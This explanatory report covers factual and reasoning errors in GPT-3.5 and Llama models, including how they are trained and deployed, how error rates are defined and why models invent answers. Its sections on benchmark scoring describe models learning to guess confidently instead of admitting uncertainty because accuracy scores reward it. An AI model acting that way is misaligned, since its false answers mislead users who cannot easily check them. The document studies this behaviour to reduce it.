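# Factual and reasoning errors in GPT-3.5 and Llama models, and how tools built on them should disclose these errors

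## The models, the tools built on them and the words for their errors

GPT-3.5 and Llama are families of large language models, computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI developed GPT-3.5 and used it to run the first public version of its chatbot, ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022. Meta, which owns Facebook, released the first Llama model about three months later. Other companies soon built the models into study aids, shopping apps and messaging services.

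The models' answers were often useful but sometimes wrong, and the wrong answers read much like the right ones. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it warned that the model "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". GPT-3.5 is no longer generally available, but Llama can still be downloaded, so tools today can still make errors that researchers measured in it years ago.

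### How a language model writes

Before a language model processes any text, software cuts the text into tokens: short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks. A token of ordinary English averages about three quarters of a word. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. A sampling program picks one and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. An answer of 300 words takes roughly 400 rounds. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

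P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

GPT-3.5 and Llama models generate text one token at a time, and no step in this process checks whether a statement is true. They produce correct and incorrect dates through the same calculations. Some tools add retrieval, which places documents in the model's input before it answers, but the model still generates the answer in the same way.

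A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives Canberra 60%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they become 47%, 33% and 19%. At zero, by convention, the program always takes the most probable token. A low temperature therefore makes answers repeatable, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. If Sydney had the highest probability, a temperature of zero would produce Sydney every time.

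The probabilities come from the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which start out random. In the first phase, pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge collection of text. The penalty at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 60% gives a penalty of 0.51, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. The developer's software then slightly adjusts the parameters to lower the penalty. Because the model is trained to predict whatever the text contains, a mistake that many websites repeat shapes it just as a fact would. The collection also has an end date. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 series on text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021.

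A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests. For ChatGPT, OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked model-written messages at random, sampled several alternatives to each and had the trainers rank them. It used the rankings to build reward models, which score new answers automatically, and then used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization to train ChatGPT to produce answers with high scores. It repeated this process several times. OpenAI acknowledged that this phase of training had no "source of truth". The scores are based on trainers' preferences, and a trainer can prefer a fluent answer without noticing that it is wrong.

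### GPT-3.5 from 2022 to 2026

GPT-3.5 is a series of models that OpenAI tuned in different ways. VentureBeat, quoting the data company Scale, reported that OpenAI tuned an early model, davinci-002, on demonstrations written by people and highly scored samples of model output, and another, davinci-003, with reinforcement learning from human feedback. ChatGPT's ranking procedure belongs to the same family of methods. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 and issued several versions of it, labelled by month and day (0301, 0613, 1106 and 0125). A study that reports a result for "GPT-3.5" may have tested any of these models, and a result for one is weak evidence about another.

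GPT-3.5 Turbo is the version that other companies built into their products. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* named three early tools: My AI, a chatbot from Snapchat's maker, Snap; a virtual tutor in the study app Quizlet; and Ask Instacart, a feature planned by the grocery delivery company. OpenAI offered dedicated computing capacity to customers who needed more than 450 million tokens (roughly 340 million words) a day, and Fortune (2023) thought Snap and Instacart might qualify.

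These are deployed tools, meaning products that show users a model's output and add their own instructions, data and interface. Engadget noted that developers could add ChatGPT to their apps either unchanged or "flavored". An error rate measured on the bare model is therefore only a rough guide to the rate in My AI or the Quizlet tutor, which could be higher or lower.

OpenAI has now closed the GPT-3.5 series. Its *Deprecations* page set 28 September 2026 as the last day for version 1106 and for the variant gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. In a notice of 22 April 2026, OpenAI set 23 October as the last day for version 0125, the last general version, and for the versions that customers had fine-tuned on their own data. It suggested a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, as the substitute for version 0125. By November, GPT-3.5 was no longer on OpenAI's list of models awaiting shutdown. The community tracker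 endoflife.date also records the end as 23 October, though it probably copies OpenAI's dates. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, so a private GPT-3.5 service could still exist.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service Azure and retires them on its own schedule. It retired davinci-002 and davinci-003 on 14 June 2024, and versions 0301 and 0613 of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 13 February 2025. Its list of retired models doesn't include versions 1106 and 0125, so their exact retirement dates on Azure are uncertain. By mid-2026, however, Microsoft's schedule of models it still offered included no version of GPT-3.5.

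Outsiders can no longer rerun a GPT-3.5 experiment through the ordinary service, so readers of the older research have to rely on the figures as published.

### Llama from 2023 to 2026

Llama took a different route to its users. Meta released the models with open weights, which means, as Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, explains, that anyone could download them for free, run them on their own equipment and modify them. (The weights are the parameters, saved as files.)

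According to VentureBeat, Meta at first restricted Llama 1, released in February 2023, to researchers, but the weights leaked through the message board 4chan on 3 March. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 under a licence that let most organisations use it commercially. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, that July. Llama 4, released in April 2025, uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. By early 2026, Llama models had been downloaded 1.2 billion times.

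Any figure reported for "Llama" calls for caution, for two reasons. First, Meta published many of the models in both a base form, straight from pretraining, and an instruction-tuned form, often with "chat" or "instruct" in the name, and the two can respond very differently to a question. Second, a published score may describe a model that nobody could download. Kahn recalls that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark results, while the released version did less well.

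Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, was the most prominent tool to run on Llama, but it has since switched to another model, Muse Spark. When Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, the model already powered the Meta AI app and the site meta.ai. Kahn reported that WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Meta's smart glasses would follow within weeks. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in steps before it answers, instead of answering at once as the company's earlier models did. VentureBeat reported that Muse Spark scored 52 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18.

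Llama is no longer Meta's newest open-weight family. Muse Spark was at first closed to outsiders, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported on a small open model in August, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a far larger one, with 816 billion parameters, on 15 October.

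Llama can still be used despite all this. A Meta spokesperson told VentureBeat in April 2026 that the current Llama models "will continue to be available as open source", but did not answer when asked whether there would be new ones. Cloud companies sometimes drop old versions. Microsoft retired its hosted Llama 2 models and the original Llama 3 on 30 June 2025, but in mid-2026 it still offered Llama 3.3 and two Llama 4 models for developers to build on. When a host retires a model, copies that people have already downloaded still work.

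That makes the present-day tools hard to count. VentureBeat put the number of commercial applications at over 1,000 in the third quarter of 2023. A company that runs Llama on its own machines sends no requests to Meta, so Meta has no traffic records to show which of those applications are still in use or which version they run. A tool built on Llama 2 in 2023 and never updated would still have the error rate of a 2023 model.

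### Words for the errors

The usual word for a false statement from a language model is "hallucination". Meta was already using it in July 2021, when it warned that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to confident statements that were not true. The word has since stretched. In May 2023 OpenAI applied it both to invented facts and to a model's logical mistakes, which are different failures with different remedies. Some computer scientists dislike it for another reason: Mary Shaw has objected that it treats software as a person and passes off plain errors as quirks. Four narrower terms do most of the work:

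- Factual error: a claim that conflicts with the facts of the world. ChatGPT listed the comedian Samantha Bee, who was born in Toronto, as a person from New Brunswick.
- Fabrication: a factual error in which the thing described does not exist. Asked about the religion scholar Harold Coward's "idea of dynamic canonicity", ChatGPT supplied the title and argument of a book that he never wrote.
- Reasoning error: a step or conclusion that does not follow from what the model was given or has already stated. Told that a train leaves at 14:10 and takes 50 minutes, a model gives the arrival time as 14:50.
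- Faithfulness error: a claim that conflicts with, or has no support in, the document or instructions the model was given. A shop's policy allows returns for 30 days, and the model's summary of it gives 60.

An error can fit more than one of these terms, or only one. If the shop had extended its returns period to 60 days without updating the document, the summary would be factually correct but still contain a faithfulness error. Sorting the errors in a real answer requires checking it step by step as well as knowing the definitions.

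### Three outcomes and several rates

Counting errors raises a problem of its own, because a question put to a model can end in three ways. The answer is correct, or it is wrong, or the model gives no answer, for example "I don't know". That last outcome is an abstention. (Long answers, which mix true and false claims, need a finer count.)

If a model answers 40 of 100 test questions correctly, answers 50 wrongly and declines the other 10, its error rate is the share of all questions it answered wrongly, 50/100 or 50%. Its wrong-when-not-right rate excludes the correct answers and is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining, 50/(50 + 10) or 83%. Its accuracy among attempted answers excludes the questions it declined and is 40/(40 + 50) or 44%, so 56% of its attempted answers were wrong. A headline could therefore give this model's "hallucination rate"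 as 50%, 56% or 83% without an arithmetic error. Some benchmarks use that name for the wrong-when-not-right rate.

The choice of rate can also reverse a comparison. Here is the same model, A, beside two other invented ones:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate | Wrong-when-not-right rate | Accuracy among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50% | 83% | 44% |
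| B | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20% | 33% | 67% |
| C | 80 | 18 | 2 | 18% | 90% | 82% |

Model C gives the fewest wrong answers, but it has the worst wrong-when-not-right rate because it hardly ever abstains on the few questions it cannot answer correctly. Overall, C is less likely than A to give a false answer, but when it cannot answer a question correctly, it is more likely than A to give a false answer instead of abstaining. Which of these matters more depends on the tool. Giving false answers instead of abstaining is less of a problem in a quiz app than in a service that people consult about their medicines.

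A tool maker can change these numbers without changing the model. Suppose a company builds a tool on model A and instructs the model to answer every question. Of the 10 questions it previously abstained on, the model now gets 2 right and 8 wrong. Accuracy over all questions rises from 40% to 42%, but the error rate also rises, from 50% to 58%. The wrong-when-not-right rate rises to 100%, which is the rate for any model that never abstains and makes at least one mistake.

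## How a model comes to invent an answer

On 9 May 2025 Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and three co-authors asked three language models for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Llama 4 Scout gave the title as "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" and placed it at MIT in 2007. Kalai wrote *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the right university but the wrong title and year.

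Llama's answer was a fabrication, since Kalai wrote no such dissertation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the example to introduce their explanation that pretraining produces such errors and that the way developers grade their models helps such errors persist.

### Pretraining and facts without a pattern

Large models rarely misspell a word, yet they invent dates and titles, because spelling follows patterns that appear millions of times in the training data, while facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. If a person's birthday is missing from that data, the model cannot work it out from anything else. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this with sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its picture.

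To make the argument exact, Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with judging them. They take a finite set of plausible statements, some valid (V) and the rest errors (E), and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge, because it gives every statement a probability. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as "judged valid". The theorem is:

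err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items it misjudges. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of real text that does.

The factor of 2 arises because the test is half real text and half errors. If the judge accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it is at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test. If the judge rejects some valid statements, their share of real text is twice their share of the test. A model that imitates real text must therefore put that larger share of its own output, give or take δ, below the 1/|E| threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this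 output, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest must be errors.

Pretraining tends to make δ small, and in this limited sense a pretrained model is calibrated. If δ were large, just scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would lower the training penalty, so training would not yet have settled.

Suppose a model misjudges 20% of the items in a test about birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The model's error rate when generating answers must then be at least 39% minus δ.

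### Facts that appear once

A second theorem ties the error rate to the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, which a developer could in principle count. It relies on the mathematician Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen once in a sample can be used to estimate how likely the next item is to be new. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are of birthdays that appear only once, then about 20% of future mentions will be of birthdays that the text never gave. A model that imitates the text will supply dates for those people about as often as human writers do, and almost all of its dates will be wrong.

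With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, sr is the seen-once rate, N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. The authors summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms other than δ lower that minimum by about one percentage point with a billion training examples, leaving 19% minus δ. With a million examples, they lower it by about 12 points, to below 8%. The authors also construct a calibrated model whose error rate stays close to sr, so the bound could not be much higher.

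The setting is heavily idealised. Each right answer is random and unrelated to the others, there is only one way to write each fact, and users ask the same mix of questions that appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse than the bound, partly because real training text contains mistakes that models copy.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier form of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It covered only text that a model generates without a question, and it did not allow for the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework also has no notion of truth apart from its source of documents. If the source is Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. This objection is weaker against the 2025 theorem, which allows any division of statements into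 valid ones and errors, provided that the training source contains no errors.

The seen-once bound does not easily explain wrong answers about the title of Kalai's dissertation. Academics advertise their work, so a title usually appears on a personal web page, in a CV and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore saw no statistical need for models to invent references, even though models were already notorious for it. They suggested limited capacity as another cause, because a model's parameters have to hold many kinds of information besides titles, and a database would store the titles more reliably.

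A model's limited design can force errors even on familiar material. A trigram model, an older and much cruder type, predicts each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it can use only "out of", so it has to treat both sentences alike. The first should end in "her mind" and the second in "his mind", so the model will be wrong at least half the time on this pair. Llama uses far more context and avoids this particular failure, but more training text would still not fix an error that comes from how a model stores or processes what it has read.

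### Why guessing pays

Pretraining can explain why a base model produces a false title. Llama 4 Scout, however, had also been instruction-tuned, which could have trained it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage abstaining.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, a blind guess at a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a better expected score than "I don't know". "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its instructions could still place an abstention below a fair answer that contained factual errors. Developers use scores like these to choose training data, methods and finished models, so models can keep guessing even if nobody intends it.

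The authors' remedy is to write a confidence threshold, t, into each question and to take off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A guess with a 50% chance of being right then scores −1 on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3), so the model should abstain. An answer with a 75% chance of being right breaks even, and one with a 90% chance gains 0.6 points.

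OpenAI used the results of two of its own models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, to illustrate the problem. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Wrong-when-not-right rate | 33% | 99% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
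| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, it falls behind. Both models then score below zero, so both would have done better by abstaining on every question. However, neither was told about a penalty, and either might have answered differently if it had been.

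Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested what happens when the question does state the scoring rule. They ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions through Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated a scoring rule equivalent to a 1-point penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score. GPT-5's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

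The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores can penalize a working safeguard. It is weaker evidence about why any released model invents answers, because it did not compare models trained under different scoring rules. OpenAI also concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". How much of the guessing in GPT-3.5 or Llama came from benchmark scores remains unknown.

### What tuning did to GPT, Llama and BLOOM

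The most direct evidence on the older models comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models: ten GPT models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, ten from Llama 1 and Llama 2, and twelve from BLOOM, an open family built by the research collaboration BigScience. Some were base models and others had gone through instruction tuning. The researchers used five benchmarks:

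- Addition: 3,142 sums, with numbers of up to 100 digits.
- Anagrams: 1,570 scrambled English words of 3 to 20 letters.
- Geography: 2,341 questions that ask for the most populous city within a given distance of another city.
- Science: 1,000 basic multiple-choice questions and 544 at graduate level.
- Transformations: 730 practical jobs, such as moving the times in an agenda or listing a patient's drugs in alphabetical order.

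The researchers gave the models every item in 15 natural wordings, at temperature zero, and collected about 4.2 million answers. Automatic rules sorted these into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", the paper's term for an abstention.

In the first of two human studies, participants recruited online attempted some of the items and estimated how hard they were. The researchers used these estimates to rate each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it. They could then check whether the models failed where a user would expect them to.

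Tuned models gave more correct answers than base models, but they also gave more incorrect ones, because they abstained much less. In the GPT family, abstention fell steeply between ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, and davinci-003. It rose slightly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and then almost disappeared with GPT-4. Abstention fell less in the Llama family, though the drop was still clear between its first and last models.

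BLOOM and Llama 2 allow a cleaner comparison because nine of their models exist in both base and tuned forms with the same pretraining. Here too, the tuned models abstained less and were wrong more often. Larger models got more questions right, but their wrong-when-not-right rate was also higher.

Many of the base models' "abstentions" were stray continuations of the text that did not answer the question, rather than admissions of ignorance. The tuned models abstained less often, but when they did, they were more likely to give a lack of knowledge as the reason, which Zhou and colleagues count as progress. Getting a wrong answer instead of a rambling non-answer is still worse for users, because a wrong city name looks just like a right one and is easier to mistake for a fact.

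Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that tuning reduces errors such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. That evidence is compatible with the result above, because tuning can stop a model from repeating a popular myth and still leave it likely to guess the name of a city.

The models made errors at every level of difficulty, though GPT-4 was almost perfect on easier science questions. They made more mistakes on harder items, as people would expect, but also failed on some very easy ones. A model might add 50-digit numbers correctly but fail at "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". No Llama model got 60% of the items right at the easiest level of any benchmark, after adjusting for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard items.

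The models did not reliably decline to answer more often as the questions got harder. Tuning made them less sensitive to the wording of a question, though some wordings still worked much better than others at particular levels of difficulty.

In the second human study, participants saw a model's output and marked it as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, even on items they could recognise as difficult. Only easy additions and a fairly wide range of anagrams came close to being safe, probably because anyone can check them quickly, for example by counting an anagram's letters. Checking which city near Toronto has the most people requires looking it up.

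Most participants were not experts, so specialists might catch more errors in their own fields. The researchers also did not know how often real users choose each of the 15 wordings. The models date from 2020 to 2023 and worked without web search or extended reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They still apply to the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 models that many early tools ran on.

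### Signals of known and unknown names

A model that gives a false answer may still contain an internal signal that it lacks the relevant facts. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for such signals using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate directions, some of which match recognisable features. It found directions that respond to whether the model can recall facts about a named entity, such as an athlete or a film.

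The researchers then strengthened these directions, a technique called steering. Depending on the direction, the model either refused questions about names it could recall facts about or invented details about unknown names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the directions also changed refusals in the chat version. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have tied refusal to a familiarity signal that the base model already had.

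*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown names. Abstentions rose from 132 to 316, with increases for all four types of name, ranging from 42 percentage points for songs to 52 for films. The measured size of the effect depended on the scoring rule. An older rule, which matched fixed strings of text, gave 369 abstentions after steering instead of 316.

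Steering shows that a model's answer can change when a researcher amplifies a signal, but not whether the model relies on that signal otherwise. Without steering, the model failed to abstain on 268 of the 400 questions.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why such signals fail to stop a model from answering. They tested ten models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B (3 billion and 8 billion parameters). Just before the first token of each reply, they subtracted the model's score for the most likely token that would begin an abstention from its score for the most likely token that would begin an answer. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. The first token matters a good deal because a model that opens with a false claim can go on to make other false claims that support it (snowballing).

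The questions came from three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable items. In every combination of model and benchmark, the margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models distinguished the two kinds to some extent. Given one question of each kind, the answerable one had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, and 64% of the time in the weakest result, for Llama 3.2 3B on a reading test. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

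Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small group of components, typically about 5% of those in the model. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that promote abstaining act mostly in the last fifth of the network, and their effect is often too weak to reverse the earlier push towards answering. Moderately amplifying the abstaining components cut answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised needless abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 42%.

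A small separate classifier did better by using the same components to decide whether the model should answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of correct decisions from 65% to 82%. A company that runs Llama on its own machines could add a similar classifier because it has access to the model's internal activity, which users of GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service never had.

The researchers studied questions that have no answer or whose answer is missing from the supplied text, so their results may not apply to answerable questions that the model gets wrong, such as the one about the title of Kalai's dissertation.

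*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which experimented on Llama 3 8B and another small model, argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. If so, those states may give a usable warning when a name is wholly unfamiliar, but may not when the model assembles a false claim from familiar material. Kalai has published a good deal about learning algorithms, so a model could easily treat his name as known and still lack the title of his dissertation. This may be why Llama 4 Scout gave an answer, though nobody has tested that case.

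### Whether invention is inevitable

The theorem in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies to a model that imitates its training text, and developers can train a model further so that it no longer does. Despite the paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn in it against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, a claim made in several papers and news articles.

Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample. A program that answered questions from a fixed list, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never invent an answer. Their inequality implies that its δ would be large, so it would imitate ordinary text poorly, but that isn't a problem if its purpose is to answer questions.

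The fixed-list program avoids errors by covering very little, so it is not much use. This limitation is hard to avoid. Kalai and colleagues summarise other theoretical work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either generate some invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. The claim of inevitability therefore holds for a model that has to answer everything, because some questions have no answer that it could find, but not for one that may abstain.

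OpenAI adds that a model need not be large to abstain when it should. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to assess each one. This reasoning holds for a language entirely unfamiliar to the model, but it may not extend to subjects the model has partly learned. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, larger models in a family were generally better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, and Llama 3.1 8B was better at this than Llama 3.2 3B.

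Abstaining also loses some right answers. In Kalai and colleagues' 2026 rerun of the SimpleQA comparison, GPT-5-mini at first got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and it abstained on the rest. When instructed to make its best guess, it got 21.8% right, more than o4-mini, but 76.7% wrong. Abstaining therefore lost about 6 right answers per 100 questions and prevented about 56 wrong ones. That would be an excellent trade for most tools, though even without the instruction to guess, the model answered about one question in five wrongly.

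## Reasoning errors and how to tell them from factual errors

Language models also make mistakes when the facts they need are available. A model can get a sum or a logic puzzle wrong even though the question contains everything the answer requires. It can also include a false statement in an argument, then give the correct fact when a user asks for it separately. Giving the model more documents may not help with either mistake.

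### Competing classifications

Researchers classify errors in several ways, and the categories do not match from one scheme to another. Kalai and colleagues describe a common division between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or external reality. The survey *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024) has three categories: content that deviates from the input, content that contradicts the existing context, and content that conflicts with accepted knowledge of the world. Other researchers distinguish factual errors from faithfulness errors.

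These schemes all classify errors by what they conflict with. The division between factual and reasoning errors instead classifies them by where they occur in an argument. A factual error is a false claim that the model introduces, and a reasoning error is a step that does not follow.

One mistake can fall under most of these headings. Suppose a user pastes in three invoices, for £40, £35 and £25, and the model gives the total as £110. This is an intrinsic hallucination and a faithfulness error, because the invoices add up to £100. It is also a reasoning error, because £110 does not follow from the three amounts, and arguably a factual error, because 40 + 35 + 25 = 100 is a fact of arithmetic. A study that counts arithmetic slips as factual errors will therefore report fewer reasoning errors than one that counts them as reasoning errors, even if the models behave identically.

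The category can also depend on the input. A wrong opening time for a museum is extrinsic if the model was relying only on its training, but intrinsic if the user had pasted the museum's web page into the prompt.

### Right answers from faulty steps

An answer with several steps can contain false facts, bad logic or both, and still end in the right place. The table gives an example of every possible combination for one question: does California or Texas have more people? (California has about 39 million and Texas about 31 million.)

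| Facts | Logic | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Valid | Right | California has 39 million people and Texas 31 million, so California has more. |
| False | Valid | Wrong | California has 39.24 million people and Texas 39.53 million, so Texas has more. |
| False | Valid | Right | California has 39 million people and Texas 12 million, so California has more. |
| True | Invalid | Wrong | California has 39 million people and Texas 31 million, so Texas has more. |
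| True | Invalid | Right | California has a longer coastline than Texas, so it has more people. |
| False | Invalid | Right | California has 39 million people and Texas 45 million, so California has more. |
| False | Invalid | Wrong | Texas has a longer coastline than California, so it has more people. |

True facts and valid logic cannot produce a wrong answer, so the seven answers do not include that combination. Four of the seven are right, but only one of those four comes from a sound argument. A benchmark that scores only final answers would give all four full credit.

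*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) uses the example with 39.53 million to explain how it marks facts and logic separately. Its dataset, REVEAL, has 704 questions. Some are about sports, some require linking two facts, and some call for an estimate, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three models, davinci-003 from the GPT-3.5 series and Google's Flan-PaLM and Flan-UL2, wrote 1,002 step-by-step answers with 3,360 steps in all.

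Annotators marked the logic by reading a whole answer and assuming that every fact in it was true. They marked the facts by comparing each factual step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and ignoring the argument around it. In 77.3% of the answers, at least one step lacked full support from the paragraphs, while only 18.5% contained an illogical step.

The first figure overstates the factual errors, because three paragraphs may not contain support for a true statement. The researchers checked 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. If that sample is typical, about 360 unsupported steps in the dataset were false, still roughly twice the number of illogical steps. Both rates combine results from all three models, so neither is an error rate for GPT-3.5 alone. The annotators also found the work hard. The researchers set aside 18% of the answers because fewer than three of the five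 annotators agreed on at least one step.

Although the models made fewer logical errors than factual ones, automatic checkers had more trouble finding the logical ones. As a checker, davinci-003 scored 81 out of 100 at separating supported steps from the rest, but only 59 at separating valid steps from invalid ones. It scored 36 when it judged a whole answer at once, and 72 when it judged each step and the researchers combined the verdicts. A tool maker who wants one model to check another's answers should probably have it check them step by step.

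### Asking for the fact alone

Marking the steps shows where an answer went wrong, but not why. The model may be unable to supply a fact at all, or it may supply the fact correctly in any other setting. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, published a test in July 2026 that tries to tell these cases apart:

1. The model under test solves a problem step by step.
2. A larger model compares the final answer with the standard solution. If the answer is right, the test ends.
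3. If the answer is wrong, the larger model finds the first sentence that sends the later reasoning off course.
4. The larger model decides whether this sentence conflicts with the context, meaning the problem's conditions or an earlier step, or is false in itself.
5. If the sentence is false in itself, the larger model rewrites it as a question that makes sense alone, and the model under test answers that question without the earlier reasoning.

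A wrong answer at the last stage suggests that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. If the answer is right, the model could supply the fact, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding reasoning caused the error.

In one example, a model had to add up the proper divisors of 220, the numbers smaller than 220 that divide it exactly. It listed all eleven correctly but gave their sum as 304 instead of 284. The separate question to ask the model would then be "What is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 10 + 11 + 20 + 22 + 44 + 55 + 110?"

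The researchers ran the test on 2,500 mathematics problems with two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The instruction-tuned version got 66.3% of the problems right. Of its wrong answers, 68% involved facts that it could supply when asked separately, 21% involved conflicts with the context and 11% involved gaps in knowledge. With a different large model as the judge, the 68% fell to 59%. This was still the most common type of error, but the paper's headline figure of nearly 70% depends partly on the judge.

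The result may not apply to Llama, since the researchers did not classify any Llama errors. It may not apply to ordinary factual questions either, because in a mathematics test a statement that is "false in itself" is typically an arithmetic slip or a misapplied formula, not a wrong date or an invented book. The total of 304 is also a reasoning error, because it does not follow from the divisors listed.

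The first mistake could also have been a random slip, which the model would usually not repeat on a second attempt, even with the same context. Having the model repeat the step with its original context would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the procedure does not include this.

A further experiment does suggest that context matters. A large model added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Accuracy fell from 90% to 75% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, and from 95% to 82% for the version that reasons at length. Some of the additions could have accidentally changed the problems, which would account for part of the fall.

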